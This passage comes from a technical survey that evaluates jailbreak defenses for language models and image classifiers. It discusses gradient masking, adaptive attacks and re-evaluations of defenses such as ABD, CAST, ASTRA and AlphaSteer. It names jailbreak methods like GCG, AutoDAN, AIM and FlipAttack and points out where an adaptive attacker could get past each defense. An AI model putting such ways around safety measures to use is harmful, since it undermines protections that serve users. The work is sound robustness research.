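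For defenses that detect attacks, Zimmermann and colleagues use two versions of their test. In the regular version, the planted examples are ones that the detector doesn't flag. An attack that doesn't account for the detector might still pass this version if the detector rarely flags anything, so in the inverted version the planted examples are ones that the detector does flag, and the attack has to find inputs that get flagged. One published attack scored 26 percent on the regular test and 63 percent on the inverted one because it had targeted only the classifier. An attack that accounted for both the classifier and the detector scored 99 percent and reduced the defense's accuracy from 99 percent to below 12 percent.

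This idea suits gated latent defenses well. An evaluator could plant examples only among inputs that close the gate, then only among inputs that open it. An attack with no gradient through the gate would probably fail at least one of these tests. Planting examples without regard to the gate would be much less useful, because the attack could find them through other paths.

Text needs a different planting method because prompts have no boundary to sample from. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues used brute force to search for prompts that made a language model produce a rare continuation, then ran the attack over the same set of possible prompts. Exhaustive search of that set is guaranteed to find an answer, so an attack that finds none is weak. The same procedure would work with a latent defense switched on, as long as the set is small enough to search completely.

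### Numerical measures of masking

Pintor and colleagues turned common failures into six automatic indicators, which an evaluator can compute from the record of an attack:

| Indicator | Triggered when |
|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the software returns an error |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10 percent or more on average across 100 points very close to the input |
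| Silent success | An earlier input succeeded but the final one did not |
| Incomplete optimization | The last ten steps still account for at least 1 percent of the total fall in the loss |
| Transfer failure | The attack fools a stand-in model but not the real one |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on changes |

Each indicator comes with a suggested repair. For k-winners-take-all, four of the six fired. The repairs, including averaging over 2,000 noisy copies of the image, lowered accuracy from 67 to 9 percent. Two indicators still fired on some images, suggesting that a stronger attack was possible. Tramèr and colleagues had already found one, which reduced accuracy to nearly zero with ten times as many copies.

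The indicators would work less well on a gate. In the earlier two-input example, with L = 1 + 4f(x₁) + x₂² and a start at (0.9, 1), the gradient is nonzero, the loss is stable nearby, and the attack converges. Only the last indicator fires, because x₁ never moves however large the budget. In a real model, even that indicator might not fire if an unlimited attack could overcome the steering with the gate open. It also fires on classifiers with no known masking. Pintor and colleagues found that it fired on all six robust image classifiers they took from recent papers. They conclude that the evaluations of these classifiers are unreliable, but the problem may be how the unlimited attack searches.

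*Measuring the False Sense of Security* proposes measures on a continuous scale. The two that worked best are the cosine similarity between the changes made by a one-step attack and by PGD, and the similarity between successive PGD changes. A high value means the first gradient already pointed roughly where the longer attack ended. The first measure was 0.72 for a network trained on PGD attacks and 0.07 for the network trained on one-step attacks described above.

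However, the similarity was also about 0.06 for an ordinary undefended ResNet-18, which isn't thought to mask its gradients, so a low value is suspicious only if the model also resists attack. The measure also depends on PGD finding a good direction. In the two-input gate, one step and a hundred steps of PGD both change only x₂, so the similarity is 1 even though the attack misses the gate.

### "Ensemble Everything Everywhere"

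*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, describes an image defense that seemed, on good evidence, not to mask gradients. It feeds a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, takes a prediction from each of many layers, and combines the predictions with a rule called CrossMax. An attack that started from a plain gray image, with no limit on how much it could change the image, produced pictures that people could recognize as the target class. Attacks could evidently follow the gradient, at least over long distances. Attacks on robust networks often produce recognizable pictures too.

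CrossMax rescales the predictions by subtracting the highest score in each layer and then the highest score for each class. It then returns each class's third-highest score across the layers. If five layers give a class the rescaled scores 0, −1, −2, −3 and −4, the result is −2. Raising the last score from −4 to −2.5 leaves the result unchanged, but raising it to −1.5 changes the result to −1.5. The gradient for each class therefore doesn't reach most of the layers, much as top-k selection blocks the gradient to inactive features.

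*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, by Jie Zhang and others, reports two of the tests described above. A plot of the loss was full of spikes. Holding the defense's random choices fixed made the plot much smoother, though a large local minimum remained. On the unit test, the original evaluation method found only 60 percent of the planted examples.

Zhang and the other re-evaluators then replaced CrossMax with a plain average, and attacks on this version succeeded reliably. Many of the same images also fooled the complete defense, so CrossMax had been masking gradients. Success against the averaged version alone would not have shown this, because CrossMax could have been providing real protection. The table shows how accuracy fell as they improved the attack, with each pixel changed by at most 8/255.

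| Attack | CIFAR-10 (percent) | CIFAR-100 (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack, as in the original evaluation | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Images optimized without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| With averaging over randomness | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| With more averaging and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

The results come from 100 test images and the designers' public code. The designers had reported somewhat higher accuracy for larger models that they didn't release.

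An earlier version of the re-evaluation wrongly put the defense's accuracy near zero. Its attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round limited the change to 8/255 relative to the previous round's output instead of the original image. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, measured total changes of 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four, and 20 rounds allowed up to 160/255. Fort found the error in the code in December 2024, after getting inconsistent results when trying to reproduce the attack, and the re-evaluators acknowledged it at once. Their corrected attack saves its final images to disk, and a separate program checks them against the original defense. Evaluators of latent defenses could do the same with prompts, which would also catch an attack that had optimized against the wrong version of the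 defense.

Fort reports a preliminary accuracy of more than 20 percent on CIFAR-100 under properly limited attacks. This doesn't contradict the 13.8 percent in the table, because Fort tested a stronger model with a different attack. Fort also argues that some successful attacks change what people see. At a lecture, most of the audience mistook an altered picture of a house for a road when choosing from a short list of classes. The re-evaluators found that only some of their altered images were interpretable in this way. In any case, the defense had interpretable gradients but little robustness, so interpretable gradients are poor evidence of robustness.

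### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers are a defense that retrains a language model so that harmful requests disrupt its internal processing. Because they change the weights, they are not a latent defense in the sense used here. Their designers reported that attacks with no limit on the embeddings succeeded only 15.7 percent of the time against a protected Mistral-7B and 9.6 percent against a protected Llama-3-8B. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found these figures suspicious because unlimited continuous attacks normally reach 100 percent. They changed three things:

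- The attack followed the sign of the gradient instead of the gradient itself, since the original was very sensitive to its step size.
- It started from the embeddings of a meaningful instruction instead of a row of identical filler tokens.
- It generated and judged an answer after every five steps, for a total of 20 answers per request, instead of relying on a single answer.

| Attack on the embeddings | Mistral-7B, ASR (percent) | Llama-3-8B, ASR (percent) |
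|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7 | 9.6 |
| New optimizer and starting point | 57.2 | 51.7 |
| With 20 answers per request | 100 | 100 |

The low original figures were the third warning sign, but the repairs point to a weak test more than to masked gradients. The improved attack used the protected model's own gradients, with no stand-in for any component. With the old starting point, the attack often made the model produce the target opening, after which the model repeated the filler. The gradient had worked in those cases, but the target text was a bad substitute for a harmful answer.

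The extra answers give the attack more chances to succeed without improving the gradient. If each answer had an independent 20 percent chance of being harmful, 20 answers would include at least one harmful answer 99 percent of the time. The real answers aren't independent, because they come from successive stages of one attack. The change of optimizer is harder to interpret. Following only the gradient's sign ignores its size, so it would also help if training had made some gradients very small. Schwinn and Geisler changed the optimizer and the starting point together, so their results don't rule out a mild form of masking.

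The same attack also succeeded 100 percent of the time on three models without circuit breakers, so the success rate can't show whether the defense made the attack any harder. Carlini and colleagues recommend measuring how large a change an unlimited attack needs to succeed, which could still reveal a difference between the protected and unprotected models.

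## What the published robustness claims show

Masked gradients can inflate a defense's robustness score only if the attack computes gradients through the defense. In many published tests of latent defenses, researchers instead reused prompts written by hand or optimized on the undefended model. These tests can still overstate robustness because the prompts weren't adapted to the defense, but masking can't be the cause. The ASTRA, NullSteer and AlphaSteer papers also report attacks optimized through their own defenses, and masking could have affected those results.

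### Tests with fixed prompts

ABD's results look most like masking. Gao and colleagues tested it on Vicuna-7B with six kinds of jailbreak built from AdvBench, a standard list of 520 harmful requests. COLD-Suffix, like GCG, optimizes a suffix, while AdvPrompter and PAIR use a language model to write the attack. AutoDAN evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm and doesn't need gradients.

| Attack | DSR, no defense (percent) | DSR, ABD (percent) |
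|---|---|---|
| GCG, one suffix for all requests | 87.50 | 99.68 |
| GCG, one suffix per request | 5.29 | 98.23 |
| COLD-Suffix | 59.86 | 98.02 |
| AdvPrompter | 82.05 | 97.65 |
| PAIR | 28.18 | 91.51 |
| AutoDAN | 2.50 | 20.77 |

Blocking gradients doesn't fully explain ABD's results, because ABD stopped 91.5 percent of the prompts from PAIR, which doesn't use gradients. Gradient blocking would explain why ABD stopped GCG, which uses gradients, but let through AutoDAN, which doesn't.

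Gao and colleagues also probably didn't optimize the attacks against ABD, since they describe no such optimization. For their study of activations, they had already collected 340 GCG prompts with individual suffixes and 520 AutoDAN prompts, and the rates in the table fit those totals: 334 of 340 and 108 of 520 with ABD, and 18 of 340 and 13 of 520 without it. If they reused these prompts, the attacks used no gradient through the clamp, so its saturation can't explain the 98 percent.

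ABD's tuning is a simpler explanation for the gap between GCG and AutoDAN. The automated search selected settings for a high DSR on 400 AdvBench requests, each followed by a GCG suffix, and tested none on AutoDAN's prompts. Those 400 requests are also among the 520 in the table. On 50 requests that the search hadn't used, ABD still stopped every GCG prompt, but only 76 percent of PAIR's prompts, 44 percent of AutoDAN's, and 58 percent of those from DeepInception, a template that wraps a request in layers of fiction.

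The abstract reports an average DSR of over 98 percent. This matches the average for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which is 98.4 percent with ABD and 78.8 percent without it, but the average for Vicuna-7B on the larger test is 86.5 percent. For the small model Qwen-1.5-0.5B-Chat, the paper lists the DSR against GCG as 98.74 percent in one place and 89.74 percent in another. The lower figure is probably correct, because it equals 105 of 117 prompts, and most of the other rates for that attack also fit a total of 117.

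AutoDAN's success is also evidence against the idea behind ABD, that the model detects harm when activations stay near those of plain harmful prompts. To test this idea, Gao and colleagues drew a ball containing 80 percent of the activations from harmful prompts. With ABD running, every jailbreak activation fell inside the ball, including AutoDAN's. AutoDAN still succeeded 79 percent of the time, so an activation can lie in the supposedly safe region and lead to a harmful answer.

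The judge makes all of these numbers less certain. It counts an answer as a refusal if the answer contains a phrase from a fixed list, such as "Sorry" or "As an". A harmful answer that began "As an experienced burglar" would count as a successful defense. Nonsense without any of the phrases would count as a jailbreak, so the judge can overstate or understate robustness.

Whether ABD masks gradients is an open question that a method from Gao and colleagues could help answer. They shifted the undefended model's activations in random directions and measured how quickly refusals disappeared. An evaluator could apply the same kind of random shifts just before the clamp, then let a gradient attack move the same activations by the same distance. If the random shifts succeeded more often than the gradient attack, masking would be the likely cause.

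Lu and colleagues also tested activation capping on fixed prompts, using a sample of 1,100 persona jailbreaks, which tell a model to play a character likely to help with a harmful request. Without capping, these succeeded 65.3 to 88.5 percent of the time, depending on the model. Capping reduced the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60 percent with little effect on four capability benchmarks. A reduction of that size would still leave about 26 to 35 percent of the jailbreaks working.

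The benchmark includes no attack optimized against the cap. Lu and colleagues also appear to have chosen the layers and the threshold on the same prompts they used to measure the reduction. With 1,100 prompts, the random error in each rate is about 1.5 percentage points, so reusing the prompts probably improved the result by a few points at most.

A bigger uncertainty is how well capping handles attacks that don't depend on a persona. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues had a model play a character in its first answer and then asked it a harmful question. The first answer's component along the Assistant Axis had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful second answers, explaining 15 to 27 percent of the variation. The angel and demon characters were about equally far from the default persona, but the demon gave more harmful answers. An attacker could optimize prompts to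 produce harmful answers without lowering this component much. Capping would leave nearly all of the gradient toward such prompts intact, so a gradient attack would be a fair test of the defense.

The two SAE-based defenses are O'Brien and colleagues' clamp and CC-Delta. The clamp was also tested only against GCG prompts generated with the defense off. CC-Delta only adds a fixed vector, which leaves gradients intact.

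### Why ASTRA's toxicity fell as the budget grew

In Wang and colleagues' main test of ASTRA, the defense appeared to work better when the attacker had a larger budget, although a larger budget should help the attacker. They asked vision-language models to continue 100 short texts chosen to provoke toxic language, and attached an adversarial image to each. An automatic classifier scored the answers for toxicity, shown here on a scale from 0 to 100. The column headings give the attacker's budget, which is the largest permitted change to each pixel.

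| Model and test | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4, no defense | 39.73 | 48.52 | 54.70 | 52.12 |
| MiniGPT-4, ASTRA, main test | 11.30 | 8.84 | 4.51 | 4.48 |
| MiniGPT-4, ASTRA, adaptive attack | 15.47 | 19.23 | 20.50 | 17.04 |
| Qwen2-VL, no defense | 50.50 | 51.62 | 55.59 | 53.43 |
| Qwen2-VL, ASTRA, main test | 15.52 | 5.45 | 2.39 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2-VL, ASTRA, adaptive attack | 24.56 | 24.21 | 9.27 | 11.60 |

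In the main test on MiniGPT-4, toxicity with ASTRA fell from 11.30 to 4.48 as the perturbation limit loosened, while toxicity without a defense rose from 39.73 to 52.12. Wang and colleagues apparently made the attack images on the undefended model, since they describe attacks on the defended model as a separate test. The drop with ASTRA is therefore probably not the warning sign of masking that it would be if the attacker had optimized the images through ASTRA.

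They also rebuilt the steering vector for each budget, using 16 adversarial images made with that budget. Each column of the table therefore combines a different attack with a different defense. A larger perturbation may leave a clearer trace in the activations, which would give a more accurate vector and trigger stronger steering.

An answer can also have a low toxicity score without being sensible. In one published example, LLaVA-v1.5 with ASTRA began to repeat the text it was supposed to continue, then broke off and described the lizard in the picture.

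### Adaptive attacks on ASTRA and NullSteer

In the adaptive test, Wang and colleagues used PGD to make 30 images against the defended model. The next table compares how often harmful requests succeeded with these images and with those from the main test.

| Model and allowed change | ASR, no defense (percent) | ASR, ASTRA, main test (percent) | ASR, ASTRA, adaptive (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4, 32/255 | 47.27 | 13.18 | 13.64 |
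| MiniGPT-4, no limit | 53.64 | 9.09 | 22.73 |
| LLaVA-v1.5, 32/255 | 56.36 | 10.91 | 34.55 |
| LLaVA-v1.5, no limit | 53.64 | 12.43 | 32.73 |
| Qwen2-VL, 32/255 | 70.46 | 5.00 | 60.00 |
| Qwen2-VL, no limit | 76.36 | 15.45 | 69.09 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that ASTRA still provides robust protection in most cases. It provides very little against jailbreaks on Qwen2-VL, however. ASTRA looked almost perfect on this model in the main test, but at 32/255 the adaptive attack raised the attack success rate from 5 to 60 percent, not far below the 70 percent without a defense.

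The Qwen2-VL result also shows that PGD can get a useful gradient through ASTRA's correction. If the attack software had treated the steering strength as a constant, or if the rectifier had blocked most of the gradient, the attack would probably not have come so close to the undefended rate.

It is therefore puzzling that adaptive toxicity on Qwen2-VL fell from 24.56 at 16/255 to 9.27 at 64/255. There are three plausible explanations:

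- Wang and colleagues may have rebuilt the steering vector for each budget in this test too, in which case the defense at 64/255 was a different one.
- The attack may have had an unsuitable objective. PGD made a set of 66 toxic texts more likely, while the test measured the toxicity of answers to other prompts. An image can do well on the first without doing well on the second.
- PGD may have become stuck, because of masking or for some other reason.

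Running the 16/255 images against the defense used at 64/255 would help to separate these explanations. If toxicity stayed near 24, the attack at 64/255 had missed images that its perturbation limit allowed. If toxicity fell to about 9, the defense would account for the difference. The loss at the end of each PGD run would then help to distinguish a bad objective from a stuck attack. The attack is less likely to have run out of steps. Wang and colleagues list 2,500 PGD steps of 1/1020 for Qwen2-VL, which would be enough to move a pixel across its whole range more than twice if the adaptive attack used the same settings.

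On MiniGPT-4, the adaptive attack made little difference at 32/255. The protection may be real, but Wang and colleagues don't report a needed control, which is how often MiniGPT-4 with ASTRA complies with the harmful requests when the image is an ordinary photograph. Without a defense, it complied with 24.55 percent of them. If the rate with ASTRA were already about 13 percent, the attack would have gained nothing from its gradients, and an evaluator would need to find out why PGD works through ASTRA on Qwen2-VL but not on MiniGPT-4.

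Zhu and colleagues repeated ASTRA's tests with NullSteer. Their adaptive PGD attack on MiniGPT-4 reached an ASR of 19.3 percent at 64/255, compared with 49.1 percent without a defense and 24.55 percent in Wang and colleagues' test of ASTRA. The two defenses differ by about six of the 110 test prompts, which could easily be due to chance.

Zhu and colleagues report adaptive results for NullSteer only on MiniGPT-4, the model on which ASTRA had held up best. On Qwen2-VL, they report an attack success rate of 4.55 percent at 32/255 in the main test. ASTRA's rate in the same test was 5 percent, but an adaptive attack raised it to 60 percent, so NullSteer's result is very weak evidence of how it would fare against such an attack.

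NullSteer's correction is linear, so its derivatives are accurate at any distance, but it may still distort the gradient. Zhu and colleagues found the best balance between safety and usefulness at a steering strength of about λ = 5. If a malicious activation has a fifth of its length in the null space, and the fit maps it to a refusal activation as long as the whole original, then the matrix MP stretches the null-space part fivefold. Multiplying by λ makes the correction 25 times as long as that part, so adding the correction to the part gives a result at least 24 times as long. Directions outside the null space keep their length, so the condition number would be at least 24.

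PGD may need many more steps against such a matrix than against the undefended model. The paper refers readers to its supplement for the PGD settings, but the supplement doesn't give them. The 19.3 percent could therefore come from a thorough attack or from one that stopped too early.

### AlphaSteer's "more complex geometry"

In their main test of AlphaSteer, Sheng and colleagues used seven jailbreak methods and don't report optimizing any of them through the defense. In a separate test, they gave GCG full access to the steering and ran it for 200 steps against three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One version had no defense, one added the same refusal vector to every prompt, and one used AlphaSteer.

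| Version | DSR, main GCG test (percent) | DSR, adaptive GCG (percent) | Final loss, adaptive GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 58 | 57.5 | 1.28 |
| Fixed refusal vector | 100 | 79.5 | 1.55 |
| AlphaSteer | 97 | 95.5 | 1.78 |

Sheng and colleagues attribute AlphaSteer's high loss to its dynamic steering, which they think forces GCG to overcome "a more complex geometry" and slows its convergence. But slow convergence doesn't establish robustness, because a longer attack may still succeed. Suppose an attack drives the loss toward zero on two models, halving it every 100 steps on the first and every 150 steps on the second. After 200 steps, 25 percent of the starting loss remains on the first and 40 percent on the second, so the second looks more robust. After 1,000 steps, only about 0.1 percent remains on the first and 1 percent on the second.

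GCG does not seem to have finished even on the undefended model, where it failed on more than half of the requests. If the reported loss is an average over the tokens of the target reply, as is common in GCG software, the undefended model's loss of 1.28 corresponds to a typical probability of 28 percent per token. A ten-token opening would then have a probability of about three in a million. With AlphaSteer, the typical probability per token would be 17 percent. In both cases, the target text would still be unlikely to appear after the attack.

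The fixed vector is a useful comparison because adding it leaves the gradient unchanged. It stopped more GCG prompts than AlphaSteer did in the main test but fewer in the adaptive test. GCG evidently bypassed the fixed vector for about a fifth of the requests, but AlphaSteer for only 4.5 percent.

That reversal is hard to explain by robustness alone. The fixed vector adds λr to every activation, while AlphaSteer adds λ(w·h)r, where w·h should be about 1 for malicious prompts. A suffix that makes the model comply despite the fixed vector's full correction should usually defeat AlphaSteer too, unless it pushes w·h well above 1. If both defenses used the same strength and layers, GCG probably missed successful attacks on AlphaSteer.

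Testing AlphaSteer on the same suffixes that beat the fixed vector would settle this with almost no extra work. If about 20 percent of requests succeeded, the 95.5 percent DSR would reflect a weak attack. If the suffixes failed, the scores w·h would show whether AlphaSteer had applied a stronger correction, which would be real protection.

An evaluator can test the appeal to geometry in other ways, for example by checking whether AlphaSteer's condition number is large enough to slow GCG. If GCG's loss fell faster with a shortlist taken from the undefended model's gradient, the defense had been distorting the gradient. And all three runs should continue until their losses level off. (Sheng and colleagues also built a version of AlphaSteer with a two-layer neural network in place of the linear map. Its geometry really would be more complex, but it lowered the model's scores on most of the benchmarks.)

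### A narrow margin against altered text

AlphaSteer's results on altered text suggest an easier target for an adaptive attack. FlipAttack disguises a request by reordering its characters or words. Sheng and colleagues tested several variants at different steering strengths. The table gives the DSR in percent for three variants and for AdvPrompter.

| Attack | λ = 0 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.45 | λ = 0.5 |
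|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPrompter | 61 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| FlipAttack, FCS variant | 0 | 0 | 2 | 49 | 99 |
| FlipAttack, FCW variant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 84 |
| FlipAttack, FMM variant | 0 | 0 | 15 | 88 | 100 |

Sheng and colleagues use λ = 0.5 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and conclude that AlphaSteer generalizes broadly. It stops most of these prompts at that strength but almost none at λ = 0.4. The undefended model refuses none of them.

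Lowering the score w·h by a fifth at every steered layer has about the same effect as lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.4. For the FCS variant, this would cut the DSR from 99 to about 2 percent, if it didn't otherwise change the model's answer. The attacker can calculate the score's gradient exactly, since w·h is linear in h. An attack that starts from a FlipAttack prompt and adds the score to its loss would be a much harder test than 200 steps of ordinary GCG.

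By contrast, the steering would have to weaken by more than two fifths before the DSR for AdvPrompter's prompts began to fall, because AlphaSteer still stops all of them at λ = 0.3. An average DSR at a single strength does not show this difference. Plotting the DSR against λ for each type of attack takes little effort and shows which type would take an adaptive attacker the least work.

### Gaps in coverage

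When a fixed prompt gets past a defense, it is usually because the defense reacts too weakly, or not at all, to that kind of input. Gradient masking instead hides successful inputs from the attacker. Designers have to change the defense to fix a coverage gap, while evaluators can deal with masking by changing the attack.

CAST seems to have a gap of this kind in Sheng and colleagues' comparison. They tested CAST and AlphaSteer against the same seven jailbreak methods. The table shows four of them, including AIM, a well-known prompt template with instructions to disregard ethics.

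| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B, no defense | Llama-3.1-8B, CAST | Qwen2.5-7B, no defense | Qwen2.5-7B, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 58 | 99 | 22 | 96 |
| PAIR | 45 | 96 | 19 | 99 |
| AutoDAN | 48 | 51 | 2 | 27 |
| AIM | 92 | 92 | 25 | 25 |

CAST left the DSR against AIM unchanged on both models. The gate probably never opened for AIM's prompts, because Sheng and colleagues turned off random sampling, and a closed gate would then leave every answer unchanged. The gate did open for math problems. With CAST on, both models and a third scored 0 percent on two sets of math problems. When Sheng and colleagues plotted the gate's scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most of the math problems fell on the side that triggers a refusal.

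This test used one team's version of CAST, run as a baseline for a competing defense, and a different layer and threshold might work better. But masking can't explain why AIM succeeded, because AIM is a fixed template that uses no gradients. The 99 percent result against GCG also doesn't show that the gate is robust, since nothing indicates that the suffixes were optimized with CAST running.

The refusal rates that Lee and colleagues report for CAST measure how well its gate separates harmful from harmless prompts, but they do not measure its resistance to an attacker. Attacks have succeeded against the scores of JBShield and of Bosco and Srinivasan's first detector, which suggests that CAST's gate might also be vulnerable.

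*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* gives a theoretical argument about attacks whose activations lie inside a defense's benign reference, and this argument applies to CAST as well as AlphaSteer. Checking every generated token instead of only the prompt doesn't help if the attack also keeps the generated tokens' activations inside the reference.

The June 2026 version of the paper compared CAST, AlphaSteer and two other defenses on seven models. A November revision reports errors in the evaluation code and states that the original measurements are not supported. The theoretical argument doesn't depend on those measurements, but it is now unknown how often real attacks exploit the gap.

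One of the attacks in that comparison was prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. If a defense stopped every GCG suffix but only half of the prefilled answers, that would not show masking, even though a gradient attack failed where a simpler one succeeded. GCG and prefilling change different parts of the text, so a defense that reads only the prompt could miss every prefilled answer without affecting any gradients. Evidence of masking would have to come from attacks of the same kind, for example if GCG succeeded with BPDA but failed without it.

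To close the gap, the paper proposes a linear probe that reads the activations of the first generated tokens and stops the answer if it detects harm. Adding the probe to AlphaSteer would put a yes-or-no decision after a linear map. The combination might well stop more attacks, but part of any improvement against GCG could come from the decision's lack of a gradient. An evaluator would have to attack the probe's score as well as the model's answer.

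### Defense by defense

| Defense | Component | Attack run | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation capping | Cap along one direction at several layers | 1,100 fixed persona jailbreaks | Helps against these prompts. Optimized attacks untested; serious masking unlikely. |
| ABD | tanh clamp on coordinates | Six jailbreak methods, apparently replayed | The GCG result shows neither masking nor robustness. AutoDAN exposes a gap in coverage. Masking possible and untested. |
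| SAE clamp (O'Brien and colleagues) | Fixed value for one feature | GCG prompts made with the clamp off | Adaptive robustness untested. Masking depends on how the software treats the reconstruction error. |
| CAST | Gate | Jailbreak prompts, with no sign of optimization through the gate | Probable gap for AIM. No gradient through the gate's decision, so an adaptive test must target the score. |
| ASTRA | Rectified projection | PGD through the defense on three models | Little protection against jailbreaks on Qwen2-VL; partial protection on the other two. Falling toxicity on Qwen2-VL unexplained. |
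| NullSteer | Linear null-space correction | PGD through the defense on MiniGPT-4 | Partial protection on one model, from an attack with unreported settings. |
| AlphaSteer | Linear null-space correction | 200 steps of GCG through the defense | Undecided between robustness and unfinished optimization. Narrow margin against FlipAttack. |
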